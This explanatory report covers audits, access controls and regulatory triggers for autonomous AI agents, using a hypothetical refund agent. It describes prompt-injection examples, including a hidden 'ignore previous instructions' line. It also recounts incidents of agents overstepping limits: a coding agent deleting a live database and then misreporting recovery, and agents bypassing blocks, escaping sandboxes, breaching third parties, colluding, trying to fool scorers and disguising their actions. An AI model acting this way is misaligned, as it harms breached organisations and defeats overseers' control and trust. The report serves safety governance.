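# Audits, access controls and compliance duties for AI systems that act on their own and hold access to data or resources

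## What are these systems, and why does it matter that they combine autonomy with access?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as databases, e-mail, code or payments. If a customer complains about a late parcel, a chatbot only writes a reply, while an agent can look up the order, check the shop's returns policy, issue a refund and write to the customer without a person approving the steps in between. Companies use agents for programming, customer service and office work. Security agencies, regulators and legislators have started to write rules for them. Agents are harder to govern than chatbots because of their autonomy and access. Autonomy is how much a system does between human checks. Access is the data, money, computing power and outside systems that an agent can read, use or change.

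There is no agreed, exact boundary between agents and other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has defined.

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs a refund agent that reads customers' messages, can open any of 400,000 customer records, handles 5,000 cases a day and may refund up to €200 per case without approval.

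### What an agent is made of, and who stands behind it

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which here picks the next action. The model works with instructions (standing text that describes the agent's role and limits), tools (functions the model can call, such as "issue refund") and memory, which carries information from one step or conversation to the next. Both IMDA and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a risk framework for agents, list these parts. Agents also use credentials, secret keys or tokens that prove to a payment system or a database that they may act. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, and its partners in five countries released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May 2026. It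 warns that thieves can take over an agent's identity where organisations leave these keys unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents.

In a conventional refund program, a programmer writes the order of the steps in advance, and a reviewer can read it. With an agent, the model chooses each step as it goes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have an action, an input and an output. Two runs of the same task may take different paths, and what the agent retrieves early becomes part of the input to every later step. So a reviewer cannot judge a step on its own. A routine e-mail to a customer, for example, may be a data breach if the agent opened somebody else's record three steps earlier.

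Several parties are involved in building and using an agent. The developer trains the underlying model. The provider, a term from EU law, develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the agent in its own work. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a retailer that builds its own refund agent on another company's model is both provider and deployer. When different firms gather the data, train the model, write the connecting software and design the interface, an injured person may be unable to prove whose act or omission caused the harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, calls this the "many hands" problem.

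*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. By that definition, the refund agent's users are the retailer's customers, who are strangers to the company and sometimes want refunds they are not owed.

### Moderate autonomy and its neighbours

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, not an automatic result of better models. They imagine an agent asked to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and they keep its model, tools and request fixed while varying the user's role. In the least autonomous version, the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user does the planning. In the most autonomous version, the agent delivers the finished report, and the user has activity logs and an off-switch. The example is hypothetical, but it shows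 that the same technology can run with very different amounts of supervision.

A moderately autonomous system acts over many steps without approval, but on tasks and within permissions that people have set. A permission is a technical grant that lets an agent perform a given action on a given resource. A less autonomous assistant only makes suggestions. It would propose a €40 refund and leave a clerk to issue it. A more autonomous system sets its own tasks. It might notice that refunds were rising, conclude that the courier was at fault, and open negotiations with a new one. The refund agent falls between these two. The retailer chose the task and the €200 limit, and the agent chooses everything else. A person is involved only for larger sums, which is close to the role that Feng and colleagues call "approver".

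The upper limit of these systems' autonomy is unclear. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job, or start secondary tasks that their operators do not always see. A goal such as "minimise downtime for this server" also leaves the agent to decide much of how to achieve it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but that judgement may be out of date.

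A retailer would accept even moderate autonomy mostly because having staff check every case takes so much labour. If a clerk needed two minutes per case, checking 5,000 cases a day would take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" covers powers that fail in different ways, and the refund agent has some of each.

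| Kind of access | In the refund agent | What can go wrong | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Opens customer records | The agent retrieves private details that the case does not need | Not once the details have left the company |
| Changing data | Writes the outcome into the customer's record | False or missing entries | Usually, with good backups |
| Spending money or computing power | Pays refunds; runs up a bill for the model | Wrong payments; runaway costs | In part, by reclaiming the money |
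| Reaching outside systems | Receives and sends e-mail; instructs a payment company | Hostile text comes in; private data goes out | Rarely |

Computing power counts as a resource, as money does, because someone pays for it and an attacker can waste it. The six agencies describe "sponge" attacks, in which inputs make a system use up processing time or paid calls until it has no capacity left.

Combining kinds of access can also increase risk. An agent that can read 400,000 records cannot easily leak them unless it also has a channel to the outside, such as e-mail. For a similar reason, IMDA counts access to external systems twice in its list of risk factors. Such access makes trouble more likely, since untrusted material can reach the agent, and more severe, since the agent can pass data to third parties or flood their systems with requests. Some agents blur the categories of access. A "computer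 use" agent works a screen by clicking and typing, so it can do more or less whatever a person could do at that keyboard, even if nobody built a specific tool for it.

### Why autonomy and access multiply

Access sets how much damage one error can do. Autonomy sets how many errors happen before anyone looks. For money, the ceiling on the loss is a simple product:

exposure = cases per day × maximum refund per case × days until someone looks

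If staff check the refund agent once a day, the ceiling is 5,000 × €200 × 1, or €1 million. If they check the totals only once a week, it is €7 million. These are not forecasts, because they assume that the retailer has set no daily limit and that the agent pays out the maximum every time. But a manager who thinks about single cases will misjudge the risk, because €200 looks cautious for one refund and the rule does not limit the number of refunds. The agent's access to customer records adds to the risk. If each case concerns one customer, a day's work requires at most 5,000 records, which is 1.25 per cent of those the agent can open.

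Risk seems better modeled as the product of autonomy and access than as their sum, because there is little danger when either is close to zero. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only call a calculator. It has plenty of autonomy but can do hardly any harm. An agent that has many tools but stops for approval before each action has wide access and little autonomy. IMDA's risk assessment similarly treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, listing autonomy under likelihood and access to sensitive data under impact.

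The arithmetic leaves out at least two things. First, errors lead to more errors. In IMDA's example, a supply chain agent invents a stock figure at the start, and every later order is too large or too small. Second, a human check helps only if the person really checks. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs a single click of approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

The formula also doesn't account for a difference between the agent and human staff. A careless or dishonest clerk who settles 50 cases a day with the same €200 limit could lose the retailer up to €10,000 a day, and a hundred such clerks would have to fail on the same day to reach the agent's ceiling. The agent is one system with one set of instructions, so a weakness that affects one case may well affect all 5,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than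 100 independent experts, adds that autonomous action leaves people less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm.

### Prompt injection, or why an honest user is not enough

The refund agent's €1 million ceiling matters because outsiders can cause errors on purpose. Random errors would rarely bring the agent near it. One way to cause errors is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of an employer who instructs a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

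David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this in December 2025 with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never reads the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all of it. Researchers are trying to detect planted instructions, train models to prioritize the real ones, and mark which passages are only data. David C does not dismiss this research, but he thinks these methods all impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability,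 though his argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. He advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent's tools directly.

In the worst case, a stranger without a password gains the use of the refund agent's power to issue refunds and its access to 400,000 customer files. He writes to complain about a broken kettle and adds, in white text on a white background, that the returns policy has changed and that the agent should pay €200 and include another customer's address in its reply. The retailer's staff have done nothing wrong, and a login check would not help, because the agent is the one with the login. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none.

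An attack can also come through another company's software rather than a customer's message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that uses a scheduling component from another company. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In another of their scenarios, the logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name. The damage can also last when an agent has memory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and stores it in memory, so the fault persists after the message is gone.

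Some failures happen without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The six agencies list this as an example of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. Similarly, a refund agent told to close complaints quickly could do so by paying every claim.

Official advice differs on how much of this risk a company may accept. The six agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data. Read literally, that rules out the refund agent as described. IMDA is more permissive and wants companies to limit the risk first, then decide whether they can tolerate what remains.

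### Three families of duty

Lawmakers and agencies have drafted three kinds of duties for such systems. Limits set beforehand, such as a lower refund cap, a daily total or access to fewer records, reduce the damage an error can do. Supervision while the agent runs, through approvals, alerts, logs and a way to stop the system, shortens the time until someone notices an error. Outside checks, such as audits by people who do not answer to the company, test whether the limits and supervision exist in practice, though they don't prevent losses directly. An audit can show, for instance, whether the payment system itself blocks a refund of €201 or whether the €200 limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

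## What has gone wrong, and which safeguards were missing?

Instructions without technical enforcement have already failed to limit agents in ordinary business use. In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which had permission to change the application's live database. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his approval. It deleted the database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin noticed the loss himself, recovered the records and described the incident in public posts within days. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that such a deletion should never have been possible and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

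That separation has long been routine in software, and it was the missing safeguard. There was no attacker, and the agent used only permissions it already had. The evidence is fairly thin. It consists of a customer's posts and an executive's reply, and no technical investigation has been published. But the agent was a product on sale, with whatever safeguards Replit normally supplied, whereas the better-documented cases of 2026 all involve frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) that their developers were testing with some safeguards off.

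### A research task that became a break-in

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes an internal test in June 2026 in which an OpenAI agent used the internet to look for information about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. According to Prime Minister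 Anthony Albanese, the portal had been blocking the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the blocks.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of old runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August, but did not notify the government until 10 September. It told ITPro that it had spent the weeks after the discovery validating and investigating the facts. OpenAI e-mailed the notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the e-mail.

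OpenAI evidently had no live monitoring to stop an agent that kept probing a site after a refusal, and it used a poor channel for urgent notices. The Australian government's systems failed to detect the breach, and Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### A test environment with an open door

Models from Anthropic, another developer, broke into the systems of real organisations during three different capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, the models must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran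 the tests with it.

The most serious case began because the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, but the model never stopped for that reason.

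In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, but it then concluded again that everything was simulated. The third model, which was unreleased, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

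Anthropic acknowledges that nobody properly checked the routes to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the third model, but it is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which carried on after the evidence had changed. Anthropic itself also says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

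### An alarm that did not stop the run

The largest incident started in July 2026, when OpenAI gave AI agents ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it did not intend to release. They worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal package store. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

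The agents got out of the sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share models and datasets. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in the package store. About 700 joined the attack, although some had recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

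Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was secondary. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score by means that nobody had approved.

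OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic brought down the package store. OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator rights there. It took the store offline, blocked the routes it knew about and withdrew a login credential that many workloads had shared. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a different route.

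The June alert shows that unusually capable hackers do not fully explain this case. The monitoring tool worked, at least on that occasion, and people looked at the result, but they had no rule that an agent acting outside its permitted environment must be stopped until someone understands why. OpenAI also says that the monitoring of models' reasoning it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it in hindsight and about its own system.

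METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no payment, and they reported that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Even if that is right, METR's finding should worry anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its work.

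### Who noticed, and how long the victims waited

| Incident | Intrusion | Developer recognised it | Developer notified those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July; two of three reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |

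In the 2026 Medicare case, the Australian government waited 83 days for a notice. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, and knew about it for at least 29 days before the notice. Anthropic reported its 2026 cases three days after identifying them, but the earliest intrusion was by then at least about three months old. Anthropic had started looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Faster reporting would therefore have helped in the Medicare case but done very little in Anthropic's, where the delay came from not reading the logs.

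Hugging Face was the only one of these victims known to have detected the intrusion itself. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Hugging Face has a security team capable of investigating an attack, so its experience may not show what a typical supplier or customer would notice.

The public record is probably also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI agents posting on a German wiki, which the company had apparently decided not to disclose. People or entities linked to OpenAI had visited the site, after which the activity stopped abruptly, so the researchers inferred that the company knew about it. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is a reason not to assume that every incident has been disclosed.

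### What the available rates can tell a retailer

Incident counts are hard to interpret without the number of runs in which nothing happened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, counted 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the 19 actions as attempts to hack third parties. The testers had given the models internet access and turned off the safety classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's activity and block dangerous requests. OpenAI stresses that these conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment.

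The figure shows that such behaviour was not a fluke under those conditions. With only 122 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent, and even that range assumes the runs were independent. It does not estimate how often a deployed product misbehaves. The models had been told to attack computers, so an unsanctioned attack was close to the assigned work, and the screening that might have blocked it was off. The figure also counts actions whether or not they succeeded or hurt anyone.

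Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. This difference does not show that Anthropic's models or tests were that much safer, because Anthropic counted only runs that ended in unauthorised access to real systems and divided by all the runs in which a model could have obtained internet access.

The best available evidence on how test results carry over to products comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, it measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the measurement itself, on one kind of task. Even a low rate may be too high for a busy system. If the refund agent did something seriously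 wrong in one case in 10,000, then at 5,000 cases a day it would do so every two days on average.

### Which lessons apply to the refund agent

These cases do not show that a retailer's refund agent is likely to break into a government website. The refund agent has no hacking task, and it probably runs on a model with its normal safeguards on. It also works on short cases, whereas OpenAI found that agents became more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. In its advice to organisations that deploy agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

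The failures of ordinary controls carry over much better to other settings, because they don't depend on how clever the model is. Lemkin's freeze and Anthropic's statement about internet access were both only text, and in both cases the technical set-up allowed what the text ruled out. The refund agent's €200 limit would be just as weak if it were written only in the agent's instructions. Shared credentials would be as unwise in a shop as in a laboratory. If a retailer's refund and stock agents use the same login, the retailer will struggle to tell which agent did what, or to cut off only one.

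Blocked tasks deserve more attention than they usually get. The Medicare agent met refusals, many of the ExploitGym agents had tasks that could not be solved, and Anthropic's models attacked real companies in two of the exercises after failing to reach the simulated targets. A refund agent often meets smaller obstacles, such as a missing order number, an expired card or a customer record that will not open. It needs a permitted way to give up and pass the case to a clerk. Without one, an agent scored on closed complaints might open a second customer's record or split one large refund into several small ones. Neither would take any hacking skill, though nobody has shown how often business agents do this.

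The retailer also cannot rely on outsiders to discover its mistakes. A customer whose address the agent has sent to a stranger will usually not know, and a customer who has received too much money has little reason to complain. Anthropic and OpenAI could search stored records of old runs when they became suspicious. A company that keeps no such records might report no incidents for years, and neither its managers nor a regulator could tell whether there had been none or the company had failed to notice them.

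## How do policies decide which systems are covered?

Every law or guideline needs a trigger, a test that decides which systems or companies it covers. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed at least five kinds, based on the size of the model or company, the system's purpose, its capabilities, its autonomy and tools, and the volume of data it handles. The retailer's duties for its refund agent vary widely with the trigger. Under the EU's AI Act, its main duty is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. One proposal from 2025 could require a mathematical proof of safety before the retailer switches the agent on.

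### Size and purpose

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider then has extra safety duties. This threshold is useful because developers can estimate the total before training starts. The European Commission explains in its published answers on the Act that training on this scale requires them to reserve computing resources in advance. A provider may contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. Some American state laws add a revenue threshold, which exempts small laboratories.

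Training compute can be used to identify a handful of developers, but it doesn't show what anyone does with their models. As a rough guide, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Connecting a model to a payment system and 400,000 customer records takes no training compute, so it wouldn't make a company the provider by this measure.

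The AI Act also lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment and access to essential services. Whether a system falls under this list depends on its intended purpose, which officials determine from the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that markets a system as suitable for almost anything cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

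According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company cannot avoid high-risk status by dividing the work among them. Human oversight does not remove that status either, because it does not change the system's purpose. However, the law firm Freshfields notes that the degree of human involvement may still help a provider argue that its system does only limited or preparatory work and therefore qualifies for an exemption.

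A retailer's agent that refunds customers for broken kettles falls in none of the eight areas, however many records it can open. If the retailer also used it to rate clerks' performance, it would fall in the employment area, even with the same permissions. The list is deliberately narrow. When preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. That estimate predates the spread of language-model agents with access to payment systems, and it is little help in judging how many of today's agents ought to be exempt.

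### Capability, and the Future of Life Institute's tiers

A capability trigger depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its provider built it for. One of the most detailed proposals is *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against developing uncontrollable AI. The proposed trigger depends on how many of three properties are strong in a system.

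A system has strong autonomy if it can perform tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must also match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3, a later OpenAI model, both qualify.

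| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three is strong | None | None |
| 1 | One is strong | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including black-box and white-box red-teaming |
| 2 | Two are strong | Registration with the national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment, which must bound the risk of major harm below a set level |
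| 3 | All three are strong | A national authority approves the safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal verification of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and resistance to misuse |
| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or over 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Black-box red-teamers see only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box testers can also examine its inner workings. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. The deployment duties apply in every country where people can use the system, so a company would need several authorities to agree.

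The refund agent has strong autonomy, since it handles thousands of cases a day without approval. Its scores for generality and intelligence depend on whether the authority assesses the product or the model inside it. The product only handles refunds, so it is narrow and falls in tier 1, or in tier 2 if it does the job as well as an experienced clerk. But the model may be a general one at least as capable as o3, which the Institute classed as both general and intelligent in February 2025. If the authority assesses such a model, the agent falls in tier 3, which the Institute reserves for artificial general intelligence. Any model of o3's class would move from tier 2 to tier 3 as soon as a company let it work through many steps unsupervised. The Institute probably did not mean to put a shop's refund software in the same tier as a system that could replace people in most of their work, but its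 definitions do not rule this out.

The tiers also don't depend on an agent's access to data and resources. Suppose a company runs two agents on the same model. One summarises public news overnight, and the other pays refunds and reads customer files. Both get the same tier, although only the second can lose money or expose someone's address. If the company cut the refund agent's access from 400,000 records to the one record relevant to each case, the agent would be much safer, but the legal duties would stay the same. The scheme therefore gives companies no reason to take one of the cheapest precautions available.

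A defender of the tiers could answer that a sufficiently capable system acquires access on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no permission to be there, so counting their permissions would have understated the danger. This is a good reason not to rely on permissions alone for frontier models, but a weaker reason to ignore them for ordinary business software, where the possible damage still depends mostly on what the company has connected to the system.

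### Can anyone supply the guarantees today?

Authorities could carry out the tier 1 audits now, at least for a limited number of systems. Government institutes such as AISI and outside evaluators such as METR already test models. White-box tests need the developer's help, because a retailer that rents a model usually cannot inspect its internals. The number of systems could be a bigger problem. If every narrow product with strong autonomy needs an audit in each country where someone can use it, authorities will need far more inspectors than they have.

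Tier 2 requires a numerical bound on risk, which is possible for some harms but not for others. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) drew on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They favour numerical estimates where feasible, as in nuclear safety and aviation. They think cyber security is a promising field for such estimates because it has mature methods and existing channels for reporting attacks, and because small incidents will probably come before large ones. But they find the severity of a loss of control over AI hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and they doubt that harm to fundamental rights can be quantified at all. For such risks, they recommend working through representative scenarios.

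Simple statistics can estimate how much testing is needed to put a bound on an agent's failure rate. If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes roughly *n* = 3/*p* cases without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 cases, or six days of the refund agent's work. For one in a million, it is 3 million cases, or 600 days. The result also assumes that the tester notices every failure and that future customers behave like past ones. An attacker who finds a wording that works will send it again, so the cases are no longer independent.

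Financial losses are easier to bound. If the payment system caps payouts at €20,000 a day, the agent's daily refunds cannot exceed that amount, whatever the model does. The retailer's most certain figure comes from a limit on access, the factor that the tiers leave out.

Nobody can yet give the tier 3 guarantee for a large language model. Engineers can prove that a small conventional program never approves a payment above €200. To prove that a model will never resist being turned off, they would need a precise mathematical definition of "resist" for a system that produces text and actions, and a proof that covers every input. The Future of Life Institute hopes that AI systems will write software whose behaviour people can verify, to replace today's neural networks, but it says only that this may soon be possible. Until then, tier 3 amounts to a ban. The Institute would probably accept this,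 because it argues that companies should have to show that a product is safe before selling it, and that more controllable tools can provide almost all of AI's benefits. But it is hard to defend banning a refund agent that falls into tier 3 because of a loose definition.

### Scales of autonomy

Some schemes make autonomy the main test and divide it into finer levels. Feng and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define five levels by the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at level 1, shares it as a collaborator at level 2, and answers the agent's requests for advice as a consultant at level 3. At level 4 the user is an approver who steps in only when a task is blocked or an action is consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer who can watch the agent or switch it off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*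 (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

The scale is hard to apply to the refund agent because Feng and colleagues mostly assume that the user who makes a request also supervises the work. Here, a customer makes the request and a clerk approves large refunds. The agent is at level 4 if judged by the clerk's role but nearer level 5 if judged by the customer's, and the customer does not even have the off-switch. A regulator would have to state whose involvement counts.

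The names of autonomy levels also cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* compares several scales, including one whose level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning that the AI system helps when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant. A law that referred to "level 3 autonomy" without naming a scale would be close to meaningless.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which differs from how much supervision it needs to be safe. The refund agent might settle every test complaint unaided, and so appear to be level 5, while paying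 several claims that a clerk would have refused.

The certificates take some account of access. Each one covers a particular set of tools and a particular environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding, for example, a tool that can alter a database. But the agent's level depends only on human involvement, which may tempt companies to add a token approval step to lower the level, even if it does little for safety. The EU's high-risk list avoids this problem because adding a human check does not change a system's purpose.

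Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* sorts systems by how much humans are involved and whether the systems use external data. Level A, the lowest, covers systems that answer commands using internal data, and they need no permit. Level B systems also use external data, such as the internet, and level C systems do so with minimal human intervention. Level D systems have long-term autonomy and can copy and improve themselves, and they must have a permit. The distinction between internal and external data is useful for assessing prompt injection risk, since hostile text usually comes from outside, but it is a poor guide to privacy risk. The retailer's 400,000 customer records, for example, are internal data, so access to them does not raise a system's level.

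Annex XIII of the AI Act sets out criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Point (e) covers the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the European Commission says these factors "can be decisive". But the designation applies to the model, and the duties fall on the model's provider. An official might consider whether a model can operate a computer or call other software, but whether a particular retailer has connected it to a customer database would hardly matter. The Commission does not treat agents as a separate legal category, and it describes its thinking about them as preliminary.

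### The refund agent under each trigger

The remaining option is a threshold based on data volume. Some privacy laws apply once a company handles the data of a certain number of people. Such a rule covers large holders of records regardless of the software they use, but it misses an agent that can empty a bank account or read a small number of very sensitive files. Coverage may also depend on whether the law counts the records an agent can open or the records it needs. The refund agent can open 400,000 records but needs at most 5,000 a day.

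| Trigger | Result for the refund agent | Would less access change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or revenue | Any duties fall on the model's developer | No |
| EU list of uses | Not high-risk; customers must learn that they are dealing with AI | No |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Tier 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the authority assesses the product or the model | No |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Level 4 or 5, depending on whose role counts | No |
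| Annex XIII(e) | May affect the model's provider, not the retailer | No |
| Stanford's levels | Level C if it also uses outside data, such as a courier's tracking service | Only if it loses the outside data |
| Data volume | Covered if the threshold is below 400,000 people | Yes, if the law counts records the agent can open |

Of these triggers, only data volume gives the retailer a clear legal incentive to limit what the agent can read, and only if volume is measured by the data the agent can access. A rule based on the company's whole customer base would apply equally to a retailer whose agent can read only one record at a time.

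### Systems that never leave the company

Many of these rules start to apply when a company releases a product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines frontier models that developers use only internally. These models often have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public versions. A developer may let one read its private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, which an outside customer's chatbot could not do.

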